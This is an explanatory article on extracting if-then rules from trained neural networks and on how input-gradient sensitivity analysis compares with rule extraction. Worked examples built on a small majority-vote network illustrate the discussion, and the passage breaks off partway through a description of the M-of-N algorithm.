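# Extracting rules from trained neural networks: methods, missing standards, and the comparison with sensitivity analysis

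## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction means describing what a trained neural network computes in explicit if-then statements, such as "if at least two of these three signs are present, predict disease". Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) counted 81 distinct methods in 89 papers. Many of these papers appeared in the 1990s, fewer appeared after that, and interest has revived in recent years. The count covers only feedforward networks, in which signals run from the inputs to the outputs without loops.

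### Units, weights and a small example

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating elements called units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. A fixed function converts this sum into the unit's output, or activation. One common choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the layers between the inputs and the final output are called hidden layers. What the network learns is stored in its weights and biases, which training adjusts until the network's answers on a set of examples come close to the correct ones.

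A network with a single unit and three inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), is enough to show the problem:

y = σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 6)

| Inputs on | Weighted sum plus bias | Output y | Answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | no |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | yes |

If outputs above 0.5 count as "yes", the network computes a majority vote, with "yes" as the output only when at least two of the three inputs are on. We will call it the majority network. The sigmoid equals 0.5 exactly when its argument is zero, so at this threshold the classification depends only on the sign of the sum. At a threshold of 0.9, the same network would output "yes" only with all three inputs on.

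No single weight reveals the majority vote, because what a weight does depends on the bias and on every other weight into the same unit. With a bias of −2, the same three weights of 4 compute "at least one of three", and with a bias of −10 they compute "all three". Hidden layers make this harder, because each input then reaches the output along many paths, some of which raise the output while others lower it. *Neural network having expert system functionality*, a United States patent, attributes the difficulty of explaining such networks to this lack of a straightforward relationship between inputs and outputs.

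Researchers interpreted some individual hidden units early on. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes a network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relation, the network had to produce the relative. One hidden unit encoded nationality, and another encoded generation. The researchers could identify the nationality unit only by comparing many weights and seeing that, for two people at the same place in the two trees, the weights into that unit had opposite signs. Baron objects that this kind of work stays tied to its domain. Someone who did not already know the family trees would have had little idea what to look for. Rule extraction is an attempt to find a procedure that works across domains.

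### What counts as a rule

A rule states that a condition on the input implies a condition on the output. Formally, for a network f, a set of inputs A and a set of outputs B, a rule states that f(x) is in B for every input x in A. For example, "If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then y > 0.5" is a rule of the majority network, because the sum is at least 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 whatever the value of x₃. "If x₁ = 1, then y > 0.5" is false, because the input (1, 0, 0) is a counterexample. Whether a rule is true depends only on what the network computes, so a true rule of a diagnostic network can describe a wrong diagnosis.

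Conditions come in several forms. The examples below are all for the majority network, and the interval, oblique and fuzzy rules assume that the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Form | Type of condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interval rule | Inputs lie within stated ranges | If x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≥ 0.8, then y > 0.5 |
| Oblique rule | A weighted sum of inputs passes a limit | If x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5, then y > 0.5 |
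| M-of-N rule | At least M of N listed conditions hold | If at least 2 of {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1} hold, then y > 0.5 |
| Decision tree | A sequence of tests leads to an answer | Test x₁, then x₂. If they agree, answer with their common value; if they differ, answer with x₃ |
| Fuzzy rule | Verbal terms hold to a degree | If x₁ is high and x₂ is high, then y is high |

A rule's form affects how much it covers and how easily a person can follow it. The interval rule in the table is correct but misses the input (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), for which the network also outputs "yes". The oblique rule matches the network's boundary exactly, but the reader has to make sense of a sum, which is harder when the terms are, for instance, an age and a blood pressure. Similarly, Duch writes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that on some data, decision trees with oblique tests are smaller and perform much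 better but are harder to understand.

M-of-N rules save space. The one in the table replaces three separate rules, one for each pair of inputs, and a single "5 of 10" rule would replace 252. A decision tree is also a rule set, since each path from the first test to an answer is one rule. The tree above has six paths. To check a fuzzy rule, a reader also needs a definition of how "high" a value such as 0.7 is. Some fuzzy rules include further verbal grades, such as the labels "Very Important" for single conditions and "Possibly True" for whole rules in Hayashi's *A Neural Expert System with Automated Extraction of Fuzzy If-Then Rules*.

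### Gallant's connectionist expert system

Rule extraction grew out of expert systems, programs that give advice in a narrow field by applying a stored collection of if-then rules. Building the collection was slow and expensive, because specialists often find it hard to put what they know into rules. Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, replaced the collection with a network trained on examples. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule-extraction method to 1988, the year of Gallant's article on connectionist expert systems ("connectionist" was then the usual term for neural networks). Gallant had already described the system in 1987, in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, where he remarks with amusement that it justifies its conclusions with if-then rules although its knowledge base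 contains none.

In the medical version that Baron describes, the input units stand for symptoms, the hidden units for diseases and the output units for treatments. Every unit is +1 (true), −1 (false) or 0 (unknown). A unit is true when its weighted sum is positive and false when the sum is negative.

A doctor rarely has all the facts at the start, so the program has to work with some inputs unknown. Gallant, in *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, the patent on the system, sets out the test. For each unit the program computes two numbers:

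- K, the bias plus the weighted sum of the known inputs;
- U, the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the unknown inputs.

An unknown input can raise or lower the total by at most the size of its weight. If |K| > U, no combination of unknown inputs can change the sign, so the program sets the unit to true or false according to the sign of K. That value may help to determine other units, so the program keeps going through the network until it can set no more. If it still has no answer, it takes the output that seems closest to being decided and looks for the unknown input with the largest weight, working back through the hidden units where necessary. It then asks the user for that input.

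The majority network behaves the same way. Recoded so that "off" is −1 instead of 0, it has three weights of 2 and a bias of 0. Once x₁ is known to be true, K = 2 and U = 4, so the answer is still open. Once x₂ is also known to be true, K = 4 and U = 2, so the answer is "yes" whatever the value of x₃.

Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas (2001), in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, apply this test to invented medical data from Gallant's work. One of their units decides whether to prescribe a drug called Biramibio. It has a bias of −4.0 and weights of −3.6 for hair loss, 3.6 for one disease and 2.8 for another. For a patient with hair loss, K is −7.6 and U is 6.4, which rules out the drug before the program has established either disease. They also ran Gallant's own procedure on 56 cases from these data, starting each case with no known values. It asked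 for 231 symptom values in total, compared with 336 for a full questionnaire of six symptoms per case.

In 1987 Gallant extended the test to competing outputs, where only the one with the highest sum wins. The program then compares two sums, and an unknown input affects the comparison only by the difference between its two weights. In his example, the known inputs give one output a sum of 4 and a rival a sum of −3. The two unknown inputs have weights of 3 and −4 for the leader and 2 and −5 for the rival. They can change the gap of 7 by at most |3 − 2| + |−4 + 5| = 2, so the rival cannot win.

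The step that produces rules uses nearly the same arithmetic. Suppose that a unit has come out true and the user wants to know why. On Baron's account the program proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the inputs that pushed the sum upwards.
2. It sorts them by the size of their weights, largest first.
3. It moves them into the rule one at a time, until the weights in the rule add up to more than the absolute values of all the weights left out.

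In effect, the program treats every input outside the rule as unknown and stops when the inputs in the rule are enough to determine the output. If a unit has a non-zero bias, the comparison must include it too. When all three inputs to the majority network are true, one input contributes 2 against a possible 4 from the other two, which is not enough. Two inputs contribute 4 against 2, so the program produces the rule "if x₁ is true and x₂ is true, then the output is true". Because the three weights are equal, the choice of this pair is arbitrary, and the program leaves out two equally good rules.

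The program builds the rule to explain one case, but the rule holds for every case that meets its condition, because no setting of the omitted inputs can reverse the sign. This guarantee applies to a single unit whose inputs are strictly true or false. A sigmoid unit in a hidden layer can have an activation of 0.6, so methods that work unit by unit usually have to treat such values as on or off before this reasoning applies.

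Hayashi used the same test to compile a rule set without waiting for cases. His program sets one group of inputs, leaves the others unknown and checks whether the output is already decided. If it is not, the program sets further groups until it is. The program then records the inputs it set as the condition of a rule. Hayashi obtained 48 rules from a network he had trained on hospital data to distinguish four disorders of the liver and bile ducts. Of these rules, 12 confirm a disease and 36 exclude one.

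### What the rules are for

Three purposes for extracting rules recur in this literature. One is to let experts review the rules and object to them. Baron reports that doctors judged Gallant's rules "reasonable", but that Gallant saw the system as an aid to people who build expert systems, not a replacement for them, because many of its rules are not pertinent. Another purpose is to provide input for symbolic reasoning, since a logic program or a conventional expert system can draw inferences from rules but not from weights. El Mekkaoui and colleagues trace the whole field to the ambition to combine a network's ability to learn with symbolic inference. The third purpose is to discover regularities in data. This matters most when there is no expert to ask, which Gallant observed is true of some problems.

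The rules needed depend on their purpose. A reviewer needs a few short rules, while a logic program can use thousands, provided that they do not contradict each other. A rule used for discovery must correctly describe the patients or machines that the data came from, as well as the network.

### Three kinds of method and two measures

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the standard classification, which sorts methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use.

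**Decompositional methods** extract rules from individual units and their weights, then combine them into rules that link inputs to outputs. Gallant's procedure is one example. In the majority network, two active inputs give 4 + 4 − 6, which is positive, while one gives 4 − 6, which is negative, so the extracted rule is that two active inputs are necessary and sufficient.

**Pedagogical methods** treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. In this example, a method would submit all eight combinations of inputs, get "yes" for four of them, and look for a short description of those four. It doesn't use the network's weights, so it works equally well on any other kind of model.

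**Eclectic methods** combine the two approaches. For example, a method might use the equal weights to determine that the three inputs are interchangeable, then query the network with only four input patterns, one for each possible number of inputs turned on, from zero to three.

Andrews and colleagues also proposed four criteria for the quality of rules, and two of these, fidelity and accuracy, have simple formulas. Take m test inputs. For each input x, let f(x) be the network's answer, r(x) the answer of the rule set and t(x) the correct answer. Then:

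fidelity = (number of inputs with r(x) = f(x)) / m

accuracy of the rule set = (number of inputs with r(x) = t(x)) / m

Replacing r with f in the second formula gives the accuracy of the network.

Fidelity and accuracy can differ even for the majority network. Suppose that a method returns the rule "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, answer yes; otherwise answer no". This rule agrees with the network on six of the eight possible inputs and disagrees on (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so its fidelity is 75%. Suppose also that the disease occurs exactly when the first two signs are present. The rule then has an accuracy of 100%, while the network has an accuracy of 75%. The rule would help someone looking for the cause of the disease, but someone relying on it to check the network before using the network on patients would miss both of the network's errors. Both measures also depend on the test inputs. On a sample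 of patients that doesn't include (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1), the same rule has a fidelity of 100%.

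## Input-gradient sensitivity analysis and what it leaves out

Sensitivity analysis is an alternative to rule extraction that takes much less computation. Here the term means measuring each input's influence by the partial derivative of the network's output with respect to that input, which is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes. Some authors also use the term for methods that add noise to an input or step it through its range.

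Sensitivity analysis produces one number per input, which is not enough to tell when the network answers "yes". Baron therefore treats it separately from rule extraction. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, however, Kingston, Maier and Lambert score a network's inputs by its connection weights and call this "rule extraction", although the scores contain no if-then statement.

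### The derivative for one hidden layer

Take a network in which the hidden units and the output unit are all sigmoid. Write w_ik for the weight from input i to hidden unit k, v_k for the weight from hidden unit k to the output, and b_k and c for the biases. The network computes

h_k = σ(b_k + Σ_i w_ik x_i)

y = σ(c + Σ_k v_k h_k)

Where the sigmoid has the value s, its slope is s(1 − s). The slope is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and falls almost to zero as s approaches 0 or 1. The chain rule follows a small change in x_i forward through the network:

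1. The sum entering hidden unit k changes w_ik times as fast as x_i.
2. The activation h_k changes h_k(1 − h_k) times as fast as that sum.
3. Each hidden unit passes its change on to the output unit, multiplied by v_k, and these contributions add up.
4. The output changes y(1 − y) times as fast as the sum entering the output unit.

Multiplying these rates gives

∂y/∂x_i = y(1 − y) · Σ_k v_k · h_k(1 − h_k) · w_ik

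de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, use the same formula. A network with more hidden layers needs one more pair of factors for each layer.

The formula shows two ways in which an important input can have a small derivative. If the output unit or the hidden units are saturated, meaning their values are close to 0 or 1, their slopes are nearly zero and so is the product. The terms of the sum can also have opposite signs and cancel. Because y and h_k depend on the input, the derivative usually differs from one patient or machine to the next.

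### From single inputs to a whole dataset

To get one figure per input variable, an analyst has to summarise the derivatives over a dataset. Let s_1, …, s_m be the derivatives with respect to one variable at m data points. Three summaries are common:

- the mean, (s_1 + … + s_m)/m, which keeps the sign;
- the mean absolute value, (|s_1| + … + |s_m|)/m;
- the root mean square, √((s_1² + … + s_m²)/m), which gives large values more weight.

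Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, present a package for the statistical language R that computes the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square. They tested it on simulated data with a known formula, Y = X₁² − 0.5·X₂ plus a little noise. All inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a third input, X₃, had no effect on Y. A network with ten hidden units gave these results:

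| Input | True derivative | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2·X₁ | −0.005 | 1.945 | 1.945 |
| X₂ | −0.5 | −0.486 | 0.067 | 0.490 |
| X₃ | 0 | −0.003 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X₁ has the largest effect on Y, but the mean alone makes it look as irrelevant as X₃ because its derivative is positive for half the data and negative for the other half. The same problem occurs with real data, such as the daily electricity demand in Madrid from 2007 to 2012, on which Pizarroso and colleagues also trained a network. Demand falls as temperature rises in winter, when people heat their homes, but increases with temperature in summer, when they cool them. Averaging the derivative over the whole year would hide much of temperature's effect.

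Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that if the mean and standard deviation of an input's sensitivities are both near zero, this indicates that the input is irrelevant. A non-zero mean with a standard deviation near zero indicates a linear effect, and a larger standard deviation indicates a non-linear one. They admit that it is hard to say how close to zero is close enough.

The derivatives also depend on the units of the inputs. Converting a temperature from degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its derivative by five ninths, and converting a length from metres to millimetres divides its derivative by 1,000. The network's predictions stay the same, but the ranking of its inputs can change. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs first. This usually means dividing each input by its standard deviation, so that the derivative refers to a change of one standard deviation.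 The ranking then depends on how much each input varied in the data, and an input that hardly varied gets a low score even if the network responds strongly to it. Converting the units in a rule, by contrast, doesn't change which cases it covers. For example, "if the temperature is at least 30 °C" becomes "if the temperature is at least 86 °F".

### An early use in a nuclear power plant

The best-known early application concerns a power plant's heat rate, the heat it needs to generate one unit of electricity. At the Tennessee Valley Authority's Sequoyah nuclear plant, the heat rate kept changing, and the plant was probably losing some megawatts as a result. The operators wanted to know which variables were responsible. *Sensitivity analysis and applications to nuclear power plant* (Guo and Uhrig, 1992) uses weekly records of about 40 measured or calculated variables from the plant's two units.

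In *Use of Artificial Neural Networks to Analyze Nuclear Power Plant Performance*, Guo and Uhrig (1992) used one network to sort a year of records into clusters. They trained a second network on the cluster centres, which shortened the training. Its predicted heat rates differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.1%. For the sensitivity analysis, they took the derivative of the heat rate with respect to each input. According to Baron, they averaged the derivatives over all input patterns and ranked the variables by the result. He notes that they made no comparison with classical methods such as principal component analysis.

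The small prediction error is weak evidence that the ranking is right. A year of weekly records gives about 50 points per unit, and clustering leaves even fewer. With about 40 variables, many functions can pass close to so few points and have different slopes there. Baron also cites a study by Hashem in which a network approximated a simple sinusoidal function more precisely than the function's first and second derivatives.

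Kingston and colleagues give a clearer example of a network that predicts well but gives misleading input importances. They generated a time series in which each value depends on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, plus noise. One network received only these three inputs, and another received the fifteen preceding values. The two networks had almost the same prediction error, 0.544 and 0.542. In the larger network, however, the inputs with by far the greatest overall connection weights were the values twelve and thirteen steps back, which do not appear in the formula for the series.

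### What the derivatives show about the majority network

The majority network has no hidden layer, so the formula reduces to

∂y/∂x_i = 4y(1 − y)

With two inputs on, y is 0.88 and its derivative with respect to each input is 0.42. With three on, y is 0.998 and the derivative falls to 0.01 because the sigmoid is saturated. The three derivatives are always equal, which reflects that the inputs are interchangeable, but they don't show that at least two of the three inputs must be on for y to be high.

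This is clearer in the "at least one" and "all three" versions of the network. The table gives the derivative with respect to any one input.

| Inputs on | Number of such cases | At least one (bias −2) | Majority (bias −6) | All three (bias −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Mean over all eight cases | | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

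"At least one" and "all three" give different answers in six of the eight cases, yet their derivatives have the same means, standard deviations and root mean squares, because the same eight values occur in a different order. A reader who sees only these summaries cannot tell the two networks apart. A reader who sees the individual derivatives and knows which inputs they belong to can, but must still work out the rule.

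Derivatives can also mislead about a single case. At the input (1, 1, 0), all three derivatives are 0.42. Turning off either of the first two inputs changes the answer to "no", while turning on the third leaves it at "yes". Gallant's procedure would explain this case by the first two inputs, which are enough to determine the answer. The derivatives miss the difference between these inputs and the third because they measure only the effect of very small changes, and a binary input can only switch between 0 and 1.

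Several methods are meant to get around saturation by evaluating the network at more than one point. Integrated gradients, one of the methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies it by the difference between the two. With all inputs off as the reference, each input of the majority network at (1, 1, 1) gets 0.33, and the three values add up to the total rise in the output, from 0.002 to 0.998. At (1, 1, 0) the first two inputs get 0.44 each and the third gets 0, which matches Gallant's explanation better. But the values still don't identify the threshold, since at (1, 1, 1) the networks for "at least one" and "all three" both give 0.29 for every input.

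### Inputs that matter only in combination

Interactions cause a different kind of trouble. Consider the function

f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

on binary inputs. It equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, a function known as exclusive or. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is 1 when x₂ is off and −1 when x₂ is on. Over the four possible inputs, the mean derivative is 0 and the mean absolute derivative is 1, and by symmetry the same holds for x₂. An analyst who dropped inputs with a mean near zero would discard both, although together they determine the answer completely.

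The mean absolute value avoids that mistake, but it doesn't show what the function does. The opposite function, 1 − f, equals 1 when both inputs are on or both are off, yet its derivatives have the same mean and mean absolute value as those of f. The standard deviation of the derivatives is 1 for both functions, which would count as a non-linear effect under the interpretation suggested for NeuralSens. But f is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, and its slope varies because x₂ varies.

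An analyst can look for such interactions with second derivatives. The mixed second derivative of f is −2 everywhere, so the effect of one input depends on the other. De Oña and Garrido mention a method by Gevrey and colleagues that assesses the joint contribution of every pair of inputs. For the 40 or so variables of the power plant, there would be about 780 pairs, and interactions among three or more inputs would need higher-order derivatives.

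In a sigmoid network, cancellation and saturation can occur together. The following network computes exclusive or with two hidden units, the first of which detects "at least one" and the second "both":

h₁ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)

h₂ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)

y = σ(10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5)

The output is above 0.99 when exactly one input is on and below 0.01 otherwise. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), the contributions of the two hidden units cancel, so the derivatives with respect to both inputs are zero. Both derivatives are about 0.005 at (0, 0) and about −0.005 at (1, 1). Their mean absolute value over the four points is about 0.002, even though the output depends entirely on these two inputs.

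### How well do the rankings hold up?

Ecologists have compared derivatives with other measures of importance more thoroughly than most researchers. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek applied seven methods to networks that predict the density of brown trout spawning nests from habitat features. They judged partial derivatives the most useful because they gave the most complete results. Two other methods, one based on connection weights and one on perturbing the inputs, classified the variables well but lacked stability.

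Nobody knows the true importance of the trout variables, so the study could compare how informative the methods were but not how correct. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, raised this objection and repeated the comparison on simulated data with known relationships. They favoured a simpler measure, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products, Σ_k w_ik v_k. Its estimated rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, which included partial derivatives. Garson's method, which uses the absolute values of the weights, did worst.

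Later comparisons gave different results. A 2007 paper, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, introduced a method that randomises the inputs. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, it ranked inputs at least as well as connection weights did. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws. In Fischer's simulations, Garson's method beat connection weights in every sample.

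Which measure performs best in a simulation can depend on the simulated relationship. The connection-weight measure is the derivative formula without the slopes y(1 − y) and h_k(1 − h_k), so it ignores saturation, but positive and negative paths can still cancel. In the exclusive-or network above, it gives each input 10·10 − 10·10 = 0. Garson's method uses absolute values and gives each input half of the total importance, which is correct for this network. However, Kingston and colleagues point out that Garson's method overstates an input's importance if two paths from that input offset each other for every case. A simulation can therefore show which measure works for the kind of relationship it contains, but a high score there is weak evidence that the measure will work on a network whose relationships are unknown.

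Sensitivity results can also change when the same network is retrained, because training usually starts from random weights. De Oña and Garrido used 858 survey responses in which bus passengers in Granada rated twelve aspects of the service. They trained 50 networks at each size from 1 to 30 hidden units and chose six units, the size with the lowest average error. Among the 50 networks of that size, the derivative method could give any variable a relative importance anywhere from 0% to 100%. Methods that step inputs through their range or disturb them were somewhat steadier. Stepping, for example, always gave bus frequency more than 70%.

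Pizarroso and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They trained 50 networks each with 1, 10 and 20 hidden units on simulated data, and found that the summaries hardly varied once a network had enough units to predict well. The data probably explain much of the difference. The simulated inputs were independent and the noise was small, so the data determined the slopes almost completely. Passengers' ratings are noisy, and someone pleased with a bus's punctuality may also rate its speed highly, so networks can divide the importance between the two in many ways. Pizarroso and colleagues limit their claim to networks that predict accurately, but Kingston and colleagues' results show that networks with similar errors can still give the inputs different importances.

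De Oña and Garrido address this by averaging the importances over all 50 networks. The averaged rankings were similar across the four methods they tried and agreed with earlier analyses of the same survey. Averaging is an improvement for learning about bus passengers, but it is less help to someone who has to justify one particular network, since the average may not describe any of the 50.

### Tests on linear models and image classifiers

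Even a perfectly stable derivative can be misleading about the data. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = t + d and x₂ = d, where t is the quantity of interest and d is a disturbance unrelated to t. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers t exactly, and its derivatives are 1 and −1. Judged by the size of their derivatives, the two inputs are equally important, but x₂ alone contains no information about t, and the model needs it only to remove d from x₁.

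The derivative describes the model correctly here, but it doesn't show how x₂ relates to t. Rules have the same weakness. The rule "If x₁ − x₂ > 0, then t is positive" is true of the model, but because it mentions x₂, a doctor could mistake x₂ for a symptom when it is only a correction term.

In image classifiers, each pixel is an input, and researchers usually display the derivatives as a saliency map, a picture that highlights the most influential pixels. These maps are easy to believe when they outline the object in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

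In their first test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. A second version randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They ran the tests with several kinds of network, on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

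The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that needs no training.

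Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. On photographs, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Multiplying by the input explains much of the similarity, because it makes the picture part of the map. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), left out this multiplication, and every method that did not modify the gradients during backpropagation then responded to random weights.

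The plain gradient passes these tests, but passing them shows little, because the gradient is a function of the weights and should change when they are randomized. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. The "at least one" and "all three" networks show how this can happen with summaries, since they give different answers for most inputs but every summary is the same for both.

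### Is sensitivity analysis a baseline for rule extraction?

Sensitivity analysis is a reasonable "baseline" for rule extraction if "baseline" means an analysis to try first because it takes little computation. It needs only some data and a trained network with smooth activation functions. It can show that an input has no influence, provided that the analyst uses absolute or squared values and keeps saturation in mind. Guo and Uhrig used it this way to find the variables worth attention.

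Researchers in feature attribution, which assigns importance to individual inputs, often use the plain gradient as a baseline, a simple method that a new one has to beat. Adebayo and colleagues include it among the methods they test. Rule-extraction papers do not appear to use sensitivity analysis this way. They usually compare new methods with decision trees trained directly on the data or with other extraction methods, such as TREPAN, which learns a tree from the network's outputs, and FERNN, which Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, lists as a decompositional method.

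Fidelity cannot be measured for a ranking of features, because it requires a predicted output for each input and a ranking does not provide one. Rankings have their own scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one by Petsiuk and colleagues that starts from a neutral input, such as a blurred image, and restores the features one by one, most important first. If the ranking is good, the network's output should rise quickly. A rule set usually does not rank the features, so this score does not apply to it. In the majority network, restoring the inputs of (1, 1, 1) one by one makes the output jump at the second input. The jump reveals the threshold, but that information comes from querying the network, and any order of the inputs would have produced it.

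It is possible to force a comparison by turning the derivatives into a model that gives answers. Near (1, 1, 0), the majority network is approximately

0.88 + 0.42(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

This exceeds 0.5 when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is greater than about 1.09, which is an oblique rule. The correct limit is 1.5, but both limits give the same answers on binary inputs, so the fidelity is 100%. The same construction at (1, 1, 1), where the derivatives are 0.01, gives a rule that classifies every input as "yes" and has a fidelity of 50%. The fidelity therefore depends heavily on the chosen point, and it describes the constructed rule, which uses the network's output at that point as well as the derivatives.

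Some methods measure the influence of inputs as one step towards extracting rules. According to Iqbal, DEDEC, an eclectic method by Tickle and colleagues, first analyses the weights to find which inputs an output depends on, then uses that analysis to help learn rules. ANN-DT, which Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws published in 1999, builds a decision tree from the network's outputs. One version chooses the input for each test by how strongly it affects the network's output, whereas an ordinary tree learner chooses by how well the input separates the outputs.

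Engelbrecht and Viktor, also in 1999, used sensitivity analysis to find the limits in rules about continuous inputs, and reported more accurate rules as a result. This can work because the derivative can peak where the network's answer changes. In the majority network, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the derivative with respect to x₃ is 0.42 at x₃ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 at x₃ = 0.5, where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". An extraction method can use that peak as the limit in the rule "if x₁ = 1 and x₃ > 0.5, then y > 0.5".

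## Reading rules from the weights

Gallant's program derives a rule from the weights for one case at a time. Several methods from the early 1990s instead search for all the combinations of inputs that switch a unit on, and so they produce a rule set for the whole network.

### Subset search

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented the KT algorithm, an early method of this kind, and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. The algorithm assumes that the activation of every unit is close to 0 or 1, so that each link into the next unit carries either its full weight or nothing. For each hidden and output unit, it searches for sets of inputs whose combined weights exceed the unit's threshold whatever the values of the other inputs. The threshold is the bias with its sign reversed, which is 6 for the majority network.

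A simple version of the search tries small sets before large ones. On the majority network it proceeds as follows:

1. A single input contributes 4, which is less than 6, so no rule has only one condition.
2. Any two inputs contribute 8, which is more than 6. There are three pairs, and each becomes a rule, such as "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, then y > 0.5".
3. All three inputs contribute 12, but the rules for pairs already cover this case, so the search discards the longer rule.

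Fu's algorithm also extracts disconfirming rules, which state when a unit is off. If two inputs of the majority network are off, the third can contribute only 4, which is too little to turn the output on. This gives three more rules, such as "if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, then y < 0.5". The six rules cover all eight input combinations without contradicting each other.

Negative weights complicate the search, because an input the rule doesn't mention can turn the unit off. Suppose the majority network has a fourth input, x₄, with a weight of −4. Two of the first three inputs are enough to turn the unit on only if x₄ is off, since 8 − 4 is less than 6. All three are enough whether x₄ is on or off, since 12 − 4 is more than 6. The search therefore returns four rules, one for each pair with the added condition x₄ = 0, and one for all three inputs.

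The cost of the search grows quickly. A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. A faster search would not solve the problem, because the answer itself can be enormous. If a unit has 20 equal weights and switches on when at least 10 inputs are on, its shortest rules have ten conditions each, and there are

20! / (10! · 10!) = 184,756

of them. None is redundant, yet a single "10 of 20" rule replaces them all.

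In practice, programs limit the search. Duch describes a method that examines the inputs with the largest weights first and stops at a maximum number of conditions. Saito and Nakano, who published a similar method in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Such a limit can also exclude every rule, as a four-condition limit would for the "10 of 20" unit.

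### The M-of-N algorithm

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin, wrote a version of subset search called SUBSET and noticed that the rules it produced were often equivalent to M-of-N rules. The four rules for the network with x₄, for example, amount to "at least 3 of {x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0}". They therefore designed an algorithm that looks directly for groups of interchangeable inputs.

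Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a unit that has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the weights are 6.0, 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four are 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. The algorithm has six steps:

1. **Group similar weights.** Each link starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until none are closer than 0.25. In the example this leaves a group of three heavy links and a group of four light ones.
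2. **Average each group.** Every heavy link gets a weight of 6.1 and every light link a weight of 1.1.
3. **Remove groups that have no effect.** The light links contribute at most 4.4. With one heavy input on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. Two heavy inputs contribute 12.2 and exceed it without help. The light links never change the outcome, so the program removes them.
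4. **Re-optimise the biases.** Averaging and removal can change when a unit switches on, so the program freezes the weights and retrains only the biases. The example doesn't need this step.
5. **Form a rule for each unit.** Here the rule is "if 6.1 × (number of heavy inputs on) > 10.9, then the unit is on".
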